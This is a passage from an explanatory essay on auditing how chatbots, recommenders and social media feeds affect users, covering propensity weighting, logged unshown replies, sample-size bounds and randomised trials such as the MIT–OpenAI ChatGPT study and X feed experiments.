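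One of the checks was also uninformative. The quality of the *next* version cannot affect engagement today, so an apparent effect would normally suggest confounding. The check found such an effect, but every category in the simulation improved with each release, and exposure to the next version's quality had a correlation of 0.97 with exposure to the current version's. Tribbia expects the check to work better on real releases, where some abilities improve while others decline. A simulation cannot show whether engineers and writers actually have the same underlying trends, and Tribbia leaves applying the method to real users as the next step.

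## Using the randomness already in the system's outputs

Many deployed systems already contain the randomness that a deterministic rule lacks. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two people who type the same message to the companion chatbot can therefore get different replies by chance. Some recommenders also show an occasional random item to find out whether people like it. Each random draw is a small experiment, and a busy system runs millions of them in ordinary use. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its draws are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so its outputs contain no random variation to learn from.

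A user's hidden distress can influence what the user types but not the random draw that selects the system's response. An auditor who knows the probability of each response can use those probabilities to estimate the responses' effects without measuring the distress.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

The standard method needs four entries per record: the inputs, the action, the outcome and the action's propensity. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, built a Microsoft service around logs of this kind. To estimate the average outcome if the system always took action a, the auditor

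1. keeps the records in which the system took action a,
2. divides each of their outcomes by the logged propensity,
3. adds up the results and divides by the number of *all* records, including those set aside in step 1.

As a formula, with yᵢ for the outcome and pᵢ for the propensity in record i, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ yᵢ/pᵢ, summed over the records with action a.

Suppose the chatbot suggests calling a friend with probability 80% when a message sounds distressed and 20% when it doesn't. The invented log has 1,000 messages of each kind:

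| Message | Suggestion made | Doing well | No suggestion | Doing well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds distressed | 800 | 400 | 200 | 80 |
| Does not | 200 | 160 | 800 | 560 |

In the raw comparison, 56% do well with the suggestion and 64% do well without it. Weighting gives (400/0.8 + 160/0.2)/2,000 = 65% with the suggestion and (80/0.2 + 560/0.8)/2,000 = 55% without it, so the suggestion raises the rate by ten percentage points.

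The weights work because the propensity cancels. For inputs x, let m(x) be the average outcome under action a, and let p(x) be the propensity of a. The system takes action a in a share p(x) of cases with these inputs, and each of those contributes m(x)/p(x) on average, so the expected contribution of a case with inputs x is p(x) · m(x)/p(x) = m(x).

With only two kinds of message, the auditor could instead have compared wellbeing within each kind. But real conversations are nearly all different, which prevented a uniform guarantee even with every confounder in the log. Weighting avoids this problem because the auditor needs only the propensity and doesn't have to assume anything about how wellbeing depends on the conversation.

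### How many records the guarantee takes

Suppose a system chooses uniformly among ten possible actions in 10% of cases and follows its usual rule otherwise, so every action has a propensity of at least 1%. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a weighted outcome lies between 0 and 100. The auditor wants to estimate the average outcome under one action to within 0.01, with 95% confidence.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, set out the two standard bounds. Let R be the range of the weighted outcomes, V their variance and L = ln(2/0.05) ≈ 3.69. With 95% probability the error is at most

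R · √(L/2n) by Hoeffding's inequality, and

√(2VL/n) + RL/3n by Bernstein's, in the form also known as Bennett's.

With R = 100, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 184 million records. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, requires about 7.4 million because the variance is at most 100.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so it has to allow for the worst distribution between 0 and 100, which puts half of the records at each end and has a variance of 2,500. Weighted outcomes cannot be distributed like that. A value of 100 requires an action with a propensity of 1%, which the system takes in one case out of a hundred, and nearly all the other values are zero. The variance is 25 times smaller than Hoeffding's worst case, and so is the number of records. The gap widens as the propensity falls:

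| Smallest propensity | Records by Hoeffding | Records by Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 million | 740,000 |
| 1% | 184 million | 7.4 million |
| 0.1% | 18 billion | 74 million |

An effect is the difference between two such averages. If the alternative action is common, estimating the effect to within 0.01 takes only slightly more, about 7.5 million records. Estimating the average to within 0.05 takes about 300,000. Fewer records are also needed when the outcome is rare. If one user in ten has the outcome, a version by Maurer and Pontil that uses the observed variance requires about 1.1 million records for an error of 0.01. These figures assume independent records, so a thousand messages from one person don't count as a thousand records.

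The figure of 7.4 million holds whatever hidden causes of wellbeing exist. This is the kind of uniform guarantee that Robins and colleagues proved impossible when the log doesn't contain the confounders.

The same log can also be used to evaluate many policies, or rules for choosing an action from the inputs. Agarwal and colleagues show that the error for K policies together grows only with the logarithm of K. In the example, evaluating 1,000 policies takes about 21 million records instead of 7.4 million. Testing each policy on its own share of users needs no weights, but the number of users required grows in proportion to the number of policies, reaching about 53 million for 1,000 policies.

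A more sophisticated estimator cannot improve much on these numbers in the worst case. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, prove that when inputs rarely repeat and the auditor has no trustworthy model of the outcome, no method beats inverse-propensity weighting by more than a constant factor. Their constant is 700, so the result establishes how the error scales but leaves plenty of room for practical gains. Doubly robust estimation is one way to achieve them. The auditor predicts each outcome and applies the weights only to the prediction errors. This reduces the variance if the predictions are even moderately good, and when the propensities are known, bad predictions introduce no bias.

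Making the system more random doesn't always improve the estimates either. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which choosing uniformly among the actions produces very inaccurate estimates from small samples. Accuracy depends on how often the system takes the actions that the auditor is asking about.

### When every reply is unique

The probability of a chatbot's reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 200 tokens had a 50% chance, the whole reply had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The smallest propensity is then so low that the bound requires more records than anyone will ever have. In practice each reply occurs once, so the auditor has no second case to compare it with.

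Comparing two versions of a model has the same problem. To estimate how users would have fared with the new version, the auditor weights each logged reply by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. If the new version makes each token of a 200-token reply 5% more likely, that reply's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Other replies get weights close to zero, so a handful of records determine the estimate.

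In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) found that the error of inverse-propensity weighting grew more than 300-fold when they raised the number of possible actions from 10 to 5,000 and kept the sample size fixed. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested the method on language models, using 4,961 real prompts and five versions of a system. Before they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision) was below 1% of the actual sample size. For a clone of the model that had produced the log, it was 26% when it should have been 100%, because the recomputed probabilities were unreliable.

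Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. The estimates still ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The old system had rarely written the kind of reply typical of the new ones, and adjusting the weights cannot supply missing replies. Landesberg and Narayan think logs alone may still be enough for short outputs, near-identical versions and choices between a few tools.

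Long conversations make this harder. Even if the chatbot chose between only two equally likely replies each time, any particular sequence of 20 choices would have about a one in a million chance of occurring. A user's wellbeing after a year of daily use may depend on thousands of replies. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls full weighting impractical for sequences of 256 steps. Its evaluation leaves out the weights from earlier steps and limits each remaining weight to between 0.1 and 10, which reduces variance but adds some bias. An auditor who does this loses the guarantee that the estimate is unbiased.

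One remedy is to treat replies with the same features as the same action. Saito and Joachims give a small example in which the logging system never took one of three actions. The ordinary weights cannot handle that action, but weights based on features can, and the largest weight falls from 4 to 1.5. This method assumes that the features carry the whole effect of the reply. An auditor who weights by tone and length must assume that nothing else about the reply matters to the user. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) does not use probabilities, partly because companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal them. It gives more weight to logged replies that are close in meaning to the new model's replies. That may work well for comparing models, but its accuracy depends on the chosen measure of closeness or on a good predictor of the outcome, and the system's randomness cannot guarantee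 that either is adequate.

A company can also have its chatbot make a simple choice before writing. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) divides each turn of a health-coaching chatbot into a choice of tool and a choice of style, with few enough options for propensity weighting. The researchers had to estimate the propensities afterwards from features of the turn and the user, and they capped the weights at 50. Estimating propensities brings back hidden confounding from any input that influenced the choice but is missing from the estimate.

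### Logging a reply that the user did not see

The method of logged counterfactual exposures, new in 2026, avoids both the tiny probabilities and the need to record every input. For each user, the company logs two extra items:

- at least one output that the system could have shown but didn't,
- how likely the system was to show that output, relative to the one it did show.

The auditor then chooses a feature, such as whether a reply is warm or cool in tone, and keeps only the mixed pairs, which have one warm reply and one cool reply. If the system chose between the two with equal probability, the estimate is the average outcome of users who saw the warm reply minus the average outcome of users who saw the cool one.

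In an invented log of 20,000 users, half were in distress. The chatbot knew which users these were from stored memories that the company has since deleted, and it tended to write warm replies to them and cool replies to everyone else.

| Two candidate replies | Reply shown | Users | Feeling better the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warm | Warm | 6,000 | 2,700 (45%) |
| One of each | Warm | 4,000 | 2,400 (60%) |
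| One of each | Cool | 4,000 | 2,200 (55%) |
| Both cool | Cool | 6,000 | 4,200 (70%) |

In this example, a warm reply increases the share of people who feel better by five percentage points, and comparing replies among the mixed pairs gives that figure. Warmth seems harmful in the overall comparison, where 51% of those who saw a warm reply felt better, compared with 64% of those who saw a cool one.

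The mixed pairs give the right answer because only chance separates the two middle rows. Distress influences which two replies the chatbot writes, but a coin toss then decides which one the user sees. The two groups therefore contain the same proportion of distressed people and the same mix of everything else that nobody recorded. In the raw comparison, however, distressed users make up 80% of those who saw a warm reply and 20% of those who saw a cool one. Distress lowers the chance of feeling better by 30 points in this example, so the 60-point imbalance contributes 0.6 × (−30) = −18 points. Adding the true effect of +5 gives the misleading −13. If the company had kept the memories, adjusting for distress would have removed the −18.

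The unshown replies also reveal the confounding. Among users who saw a warm reply, 45% felt better if the unshown candidate was also warm, and 60% if it was cool. The unseen reply cannot have caused this 15-point difference, so the chatbot's tone must have depended on something about the users that was related to whether they felt better.

The comparison estimates an average effect over users and the pairs of replies the system happened to write for them. It provides no estimate for users whose candidate replies were always both warm. Counting the unmixed pairs as showing no effect would shrink the estimate from five points to two, since they make up 60% of the log. Comparing pairs of two warm replies with pairs of two cool ones would be worse, because they come from different kinds of users.

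With equal odds, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 295,000 mixed pairs for an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence. If 40% of pairs are mixed, that requires about 740,000 users. The sample size doesn't depend on the length of the replies or the number of hidden causes.

If the system favoured one member of the pair, the auditor weights each outcome by the inverse of the probability that the system would choose the shown reply over the other. If the shown reply was four times as likely as the other, that probability is 80% and the weight is 1.25. If the less likely reply was shown instead, the probability is 20% and the weight is 5. Only the ratio between the two replies' probabilities matters, so each may be as small as 10⁻⁶⁰. The ratio can also be extreme when the replies are long, so it is safer for the company to generate two replies and toss a coin to decide which to show.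 If a recommender always shows its first choice, a log of its runner-up items is useless here because those items had no chance of being shown.

### Rerunning the model

Companies rarely log the probabilities of what they show. But if the model still exists, the auditor can run it again on the same inputs and see how often its replies have the feature.

Suppose a user saw a warm reply, and P is the unknown probability that the model answers that message warmly. The auditor needs 1/P as the weight. If the auditor reruns the model a fixed number of times and inverts the share of warm replies, the weight will be too high on average, and adding more users doesn't remove this bias. The auditor can avoid it by rerunning the model until a warm reply has come up r times. If that takes T reruns, T/r averages exactly 1/P for any r. With P = 20% and r = 5, the auditor needs 25 reruns on average, and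 the estimated weight varies around the true value of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. With r = 10, the extra noise raises the number of users needed by roughly a tenth at most.

Some messages almost always get a warm reply, so the rare cool replies would need very large weights and many reruns. The auditor can restrict the study to messages for which P is between, say, 10% and 90%, and report that the result applies only to those messages.

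The right weights depend on how the pair was generated. If the second reply is an independent rerun on the same inputs, either reply was equally likely to be the one shown. The auditor should then compare the mixed pairs without weights, because weighting them by 1/P would correct for the same imbalance twice.

Reruns are valid only if they reproduce the system the user interacted with, including the same model version, instructions, memories and temperature. The auditor can test this by checking whether, among messages that get a warm reply in 70% of reruns, about 70% of the original replies were also warm. A clear mismatch means something has changed.

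### The effect of a feature and whatever comes with it

The five-point benefit includes the effects of anything else this chatbot tends to do in its warm replies. Suppose warmth alone adds two points, asking the user a question adds five, and in 60% of mixed pairs the warm reply asks a question and the cool one doesn't. The estimate is then 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 points. A company will get all five points in those conversations if it always sends the warmer of its two candidates rather than the cooler, but only two if it rewrites cool replies in a warmer tone and changes nothing else.

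The auditor can sometimes separate the effect of tone from the effect of asking a question by keeping only pairs that differ in tone but agree on whether they ask a question. If the chatbot always varies tone and questions together, no such pairs exist. The result may also not carry over to the next version of the model, which could express warmth differently.

The estimate also leaves out the effect of having the chatbot at all, because both replies in every pair come from it and no pair includes a user who got no reply or had never registered. A researcher could find from the pairs that one kind of reply is better for users than another, even if the chatbot as a whole harms them. A single reply is also a very small part of a user's year. If it changed the chance of doing well a year later by a tenth of a percentage point, estimating that effect to within its own size would take about 30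 million mixed pairs.

### An audit of recommendations with random insertions

Some recommendation logs contain deliberate randomness. One example is KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, which sometimes replaced a video in a recommendation list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used these insertions to check the common business practice of ranking video categories by how much of each video people watch.

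The comparison between random insertions and ordinary recommendations covered 17 days in 2022 and was limited to the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos for both. This left 467,919 random viewings and 180,645 ordinary ones in 38 categories. People watched an average of 34% of a video when the app recommended it and 13% when it appeared at random.

Compared with the random insertions, the averages for individual categories were off by 19 percentage points, mostly because of a general shift that affected every category. Without the shift, the error was about 5 points, and seven of the ten highest-ranked categories were the same in both logs. Adjusting for some users watching more of everything, and taking the overall level from the random insertions, cut the total error by 80%. It cut the error in the differences *between* categories by only 21% and did not reliably improve the ranking, so reporting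 only the 80% would make the adjustment seem much better than it is.

A correction based on real randomness did better. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for each category in the first nine days and used it to correct the next eight. The average error fell from 18.5 points to 2.5, compared with 5.3 for a single correction applied to all categories. But they found no reliable improvement in choosing the top categories after allowing for the number of comparisons.

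Zhang and colleagues do not claim that any category causes people to watch more, because a random insertion changes which video a person sees but cannot move a video into another category. They also do not claim that their correction is universally valid. People watched more of the same video when the app had recommended it, but Zhang and colleagues do not attribute this to the recommendation, since the viewings could also differ in time, position in the list or the viewer's state of mind. Their results apply to the half of users whose ordinary recommendations covered at least five categories, on one platform over a few weeks.

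Kuaishou could have made a stronger analysis possible by including in the dataset the probability of each insertion, its position in the list and the video it replaced. The replaced video is close to the unshown item that a paired comparison needs, and the probability would help to weight the comparison.

Even with known probabilities, the estimate could still have been imprecise. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues where the probabilities were known but overlap was weak, the effective sample size was 5% of the records. Weighting had an average error of 5.2 points in the differences between categories, compared with 2.1 for a simple adjustment for users' general viewing habits. Raising the number of viewings per user from 60 to 300 cut the error of weighting from 5.4 points to 2.6. Unlike weighting, the simple adjustment is not guaranteed to approach the truth as the sample grows, but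 it was more accurate at the sample size available.

### Who has to log what

An auditor usually cannot reconstruct this information afterwards, and several groups have to agree to keep it:

| Who | What they need to keep |
|---|---|
| The team running the chatbot | The inputs, the reply, the model version and temperature, and one unsent reply with the odds of sending it |
| The model's supplier, if it is another company | The probabilities at the time of writing, or continued access to the same version |
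| Teams running filters and human review | Every change between the model's choice and what the user saw |
| The team measuring outcomes | The same outcome after the same delay for every user |

The last two are easy to overlook. Agarwal and colleagues describe editors at the news site MSN who sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the algorithm, and note that a typical system would record only the editors' choice. The logged propensity would then belong to a story that the reader never saw. They also warn that outcomes arrive at different speeds. Clicks on sensational headlines come quickly, so an analysis that starts too early will favour those headlines. Their service waits the same length of time before releasing each record.

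Unsent replies draw on private conversations, so they need the same protection as sent ones. The company also has to start logging before the audited period begins, because even researchers vetted under the Digital Services Act cannot obtain probabilities that the company did not store.

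## Running experiments instead

Comparing pairs of candidate replies doesn't show whether people would be better off without the chatbot. To learn that, someone has to randomly assign who gets it. Experimentalists think an auditor should do this whenever possible. Their main argument is that an auditor who assigns the chatbot by coin toss knows why each person got it, and so doesn't have to assume strong faithfulness or a complete list of confounders, which no log can confirm.

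### How a coin toss removes the confounder

In the causal graph for the effect of use, prior distress (Z) has an arrow into use (X). If a coin toss settles who gets the chatbot, distress no longer influences use and the arrow disappears. Robins and colleagues note that uniformly consistent tests are therefore possible in a randomised experiment. The factor p(x | z) in the joint distribution becomes a constant, 1/2, so the people who get the chatbot and those who don't have the same mix of distress as the whole population. The formulas for seeing and setting then agree:

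θ = E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0].

Here is the invented population of 1,000 people again, this time with a coin toss deciding who uses the chatbot:

| Before registering | Given the chatbot | Doing well | Not given it | Doing well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 250 | 125 (50%) | 250 | 100 (40%) |
| Not in distress | 250 | 200 (80%) | 250 | 175 (70%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 325 (65%) | 500 | 275 (55%) |

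The auditor still has only the bottom row, but it now shows the true effect of plus ten points. The original log was also consistent with a chatbot that lowers the share of people doing well by eight points, and with one that has no effect. In an experiment, the harmful chatbot would produce 56% doing well with it and 64% without it, while the one with no effect would produce 60% in both groups, so the auditor could distinguish all three cases. The coin also balances other unrecorded factors between the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the experiment grows.

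An experiment also prevents confounding from masking a large effect. In the earlier example where severe isolation exactly masked a 25-point benefit, an experiment would show 75% doing well with the chatbot and 50% without it. The auditor doesn't need to assume faithfulness, because the effect is the difference between two recorded proportions.

### How many people the guarantee takes

Suppose the auditor wants to know the difference between the two proportions to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. For the average of n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error above t to 2·exp(−2nt²). The simplest approach is to estimate the proportion in each arm (each group that the coin creates) to within 0.005. Both estimates must be good at once, so the auditor allows each a 2.5% chance of failure:

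2 · exp(−2n · 0.005²) = 0.025, which gives n = ln(80)/0.00005 ≈ 88,000 people per arm.

This is more than necessary, because the estimates for the two arms are rarely both off by the maximum in opposite directions. Applying the inequality directly to the difference shows that the probability of an error above t is at most 2·exp(−nt²), so about 37,000 people per arm are enough.

| Largest error in the difference | People per arm, bounding each arm | People per arm, bounding the difference |
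|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 88,000 | 37,000 |
| 0.001 | 8.8 million | 3.7 million |

These numbers hold whatever the truth is, even if there are hidden causes. The usual normal approximation gives about 19,000 samples per arm for an error of 0.01. It is accurate at this sample size but is not a strict guarantee.

With 37,000 people per arm, the auditor can report "an effect" if the gap exceeds one percentage point and "no effect" otherwise. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, and so is the chance of missing any effect of two points or more. This sample size is the n₀ in the definition of uniform consistency.

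### Experiments on the system

Some experiments randomise a system's inputs and record its outputs. These show how the system behaves and need no users. Others randomise what happens to people and record how they fare.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve language models to choose one of five invented hotels. They drew each hotel's price, guest rating and other features at random and shuffled the order of the list. Among real hotels, a high rating tends to go with other qualities that a researcher hasn't recorded, but here the random draw breaks that link. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main part of the experiment, for three types of traveller and with nine wordings of the request. The effects, averaged over the models, were:

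| Change to a hotel | Change in its chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest guest rating instead of the lowest | +31.6 |
| Highest price instead of the lowest | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| More reviews | +8.3 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 |

Being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, and roughly ten times that for one model. The models seldom mentioned list position when they explained their choices, so an auditor who relied on the explanations would have missed the effect.

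Baig and colleagues simulated the experiment in advance and found that it could detect effects of between 1.8 and 2.9 points with 80% power. This makes the result for management responses informative, and a separate test ruled out an effect as large as 1.5 points. This kind of precision is fairly easy to get, since each further observation takes only one more call to the model. But the experiment covers only the final choice from a given list. It can't show how a hotel gets onto the list, or whether travellers book what the model recommends.

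Auditing a personalised feed is harder, because what a user sees depends on everything they have done before. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents pose as users of the social network X. They wrote 14 personas, each with traits such as age, education and political views, and ran 80 accounts for each persona over 24 days from the 2024 US election. For every post, the language model GPT-4o decided whether the persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

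Among real users, age and behaviour are correlated, so a difference between the feeds of older and younger people could come from either. To separate the two, Morosini and colleagues gave all 80 accounts of a persona the same instructions, but a random quarter of them displayed a different age, another quarter a different gender and another a different location. Any systematic difference between these groups must come from the platform's response to the profile.

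Changing the profile made little difference on average across personas. Only two of 18 effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Of 252 estimates for individual personas, however, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and joint tests rejected the hypothesis of no effect for all six types of content. The same change of profile apparently gave some personas more of a type of content and others less, so the effects cancelled in the average. Morosini and colleagues treat the persona-level results as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

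Each account also browsed both of X's feeds, the algorithmic one and the chronological one. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed, making up about 5.4% of posts compared with 3.9% in the chronological feed. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common, and left-leaning posts showed no clear difference. I trust these figures less than the comparison of profiles, because any oddities in GPT-4o's behaviour are the same for every profile of a persona but can still affect how toxic or political the algorithmic feed becomes. All the accounts were also new, and X may treat established users differently.

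Experiments with real users can have the same limited purpose. Twitter (now X) and a group of academics randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that they found the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it favoured extreme groups. This result concerns what people saw, but an auditor who wants to know how a system affects its users has to measure the users themselves.

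### A month of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, impersonal or open-ended), giving nine arms of about 109 people each.

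Participants who used a voice version ended the month slightly less lonely than those who typed. The coefficients were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one, on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. Voice users were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 and 0.11 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5.

These estimates adjust for how many minutes a day people used the chatbot, which was itself affected by the version they were assigned. People averaged 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text, so someone who used the chatbot for six minutes a day was typical in the voice arm but unusually keen in the text arm. The adjustment compares these two kinds of user, who may well differ in other ways, and so loses some of the protection that random assignment provided. Comparing the arms without adjusting for usage would have kept that protection.

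The finding that attracts most concern is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. The trial assigned only a daily minimum of use and participants chose how much more to use it, so the evidence on this question is observational. People who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more, which is the kind of confounding that worries the auditor of the companion chatbot. Fang and colleagues therefore describe the finding as a correlation.

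The trial also had no arm without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial can compare versions of ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how using ChatGPT affects people compared with not using it.

An auditor of the companion chatbot could fill this gap by making a random half of new registrants wait a few months for access. Some of those waiting would use a competitor's chatbot, and some people with access would never use the one they signed up for. If the waiting list lowers chatbot use by 70 percentage points instead of 100, the measured effect shrinks to about 70% of its full size, and the auditor needs about twice as many people to detect it.

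OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also analyzed ordinary ChatGPT use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025). Automated classifiers searched more than three million conversations for emotional content, such as seeking support or expressing affection. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. Someone who had only these logs might conclude that voice makes people much more emotional with the chatbot.

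In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence of this. The text version of the chatbot even expressed emotion more often than the voice versions did. They suggest that people who want emotional engagement choose voice, which would explain the pattern in the logs. They also say the logs don't contain enough information about users to tell whether the chatbot or something in a user's life caused a change in behaviour.

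### Experiments on social media feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed what people saw on X without the company's help. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and inserted more of them for others, while the control groups kept their normal feed.

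The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension began to change the feeds after the third day. Of 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 finished. Afterwards they rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| Experiment | People | Change in hostile posts seen | Effect on warmth (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) |
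| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |

The extension removed nothing from anyone's feed. One of the researchers attributes this choice to concerns about censorship, according to Northeastern University. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended the approach to five ways of reordering feeds, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. It found statistically significant effects on polarization, positive experiences and time spent on the platforms.

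In both studies, the researchers tested their own rankings. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, using a setting that lets people choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned each participant to one feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 people at the end.

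| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (95% interval) | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

The first column covers about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the second about 3,800 who had been using the algorithmic one. None of the changes in the second column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither switch had a detectable effect on polarization or party loyalty.

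Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has lasting effects because it leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they continue to follow after switching it off. They found such a change in the accounts people followed. However, the experiment did not assign participants' original settings, so those who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to political content than other participants.

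The asymmetry matters for any experiment that removes a system. If the company withdrew the companion chatbot from a random half of its long-term users and found no change in their wellbeing, the chatbot might still have harmed them when they started using it. An auditor who wants to know what happens when people start using it needs to experiment on new users.

### Small effects and rare harms

The sample size an experiment needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so experiments are weak at detecting small effects. The economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao made this objection about online advertising, where even experiments on millions of people left it very uncertain whether the ads had paid for themselves. Shoppers' spending varies far more than an advert could raise it. If the standard deviation of spending is ten times its average, detecting a 5% rise with 80% power takes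 about 630,000 people per arm.

Rare harms are just as hard to detect. Suppose one user in a thousand comes to serious harm in a year, and the chatbot raises this to 1.2 in a thousand. In a service with 20 million users, 4,000 more people would be harmed each year. An experiment would need about 430,000 people per arm to detect the increase. A large company could run one that size, but an outside researcher almost certainly could not.

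The feed experiments are also close to the limits of what their samples can detect. If hiding hostile posts warms people's feelings by two degrees, an experiment as precise as that of Piccardi and colleagues would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting one degree with 80% power would take about 5,700 people instead of 727. Low-powered experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, so I'd regard the two degrees as a rough figure. In the X experiment, about 600 people in each arm had started on the chronological feed. With that many people, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 7.8 points, which is larger than any of the effects in the table. The reported intervals are narrower because they use the normal approximation.

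This is a weakness, but an experiment that is too small has a wide interval, so the auditor can see the problem and fix it by recruiting more people. An auditor working from a confounded log can't detect the bias from the width of the interval or remove it by adding more people.

### Who takes part, and for how long

Phang and colleagues believe that people should be told about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and choose whether to join. I agree, especially where researchers suspect harm, but requiring consent means that the results of these experiments describe volunteers. In the ChatGPT trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and the average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day. The guarantee from randomisation covers people like those who took part, and extending it to everyone else requires an assumption that we can't test with the experiment's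 data.

The people an auditor worries about most may hardly appear in such a sample. In the ordinary logs, a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. If 1% of users are at risk, the roughly 330 people who used each version of ChatGPT in the trial would include about three at-risk users. Even if the chatbot made those three 20 percentage points less likely to do well, the average would move by only 0.2 points. Recruiting heavy users and randomising among them would work much better, and Phang and colleagues recommend concentrating on such users.

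Experiments are also short, and four weeks may be too little time for dependence to develop or for someone to lose touch with friends. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment. They surveyed people the day after the study ended, so it is unclear how long the change in political feelings lasted.

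Longer experiments tend to lose more people, which can bring back confounding. In the ChatGPT trial, 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. If the people who felt worst with one version were the most likely to quit, that version would look better than it was, despite random assignment.

Gauthier and colleagues had this problem on a smaller scale. Of the people who had to change feeds, 22.7% dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who could keep theirs. To see how much this could matter, they calculated Lee bounds. This method removes the surplus from the group with more finishers and estimates the effect twice, first without the highest outcomes and then without the lowest. Here the surplus is about 2% of the group. The method assumes that the assignment doesn't make some people quit and others stay. They conclude that dropouts do not explain their results.

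### When the platform changes during the experiment

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. In one, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues recount that the switch changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Many people took the result as evidence that the algorithm was politically harmless.

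Critics later objected that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, during the experiment. Random assignment still made the two groups comparable. But the people who kept the algorithmic feed had an unusual version of it, and a null result for that version is weak evidence about the algorithm Meta normally ran. The academics had depended on the company to operate the system they were studying.

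Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, partly to avoid such concerns. This left them with a smaller sample, and for most participants they had to rely on self-reports of which feed they had used (85% said they had mostly or always kept to the assigned one). They acknowledge that a platform can still change its algorithm at any time without researchers noticing. An auditor with legal powers should therefore ask for a dated record of every change to the system during the experiment, and report which versions the result covers.

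Randomising individuals also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which is often false in a market.

### Applying a trial to a new version

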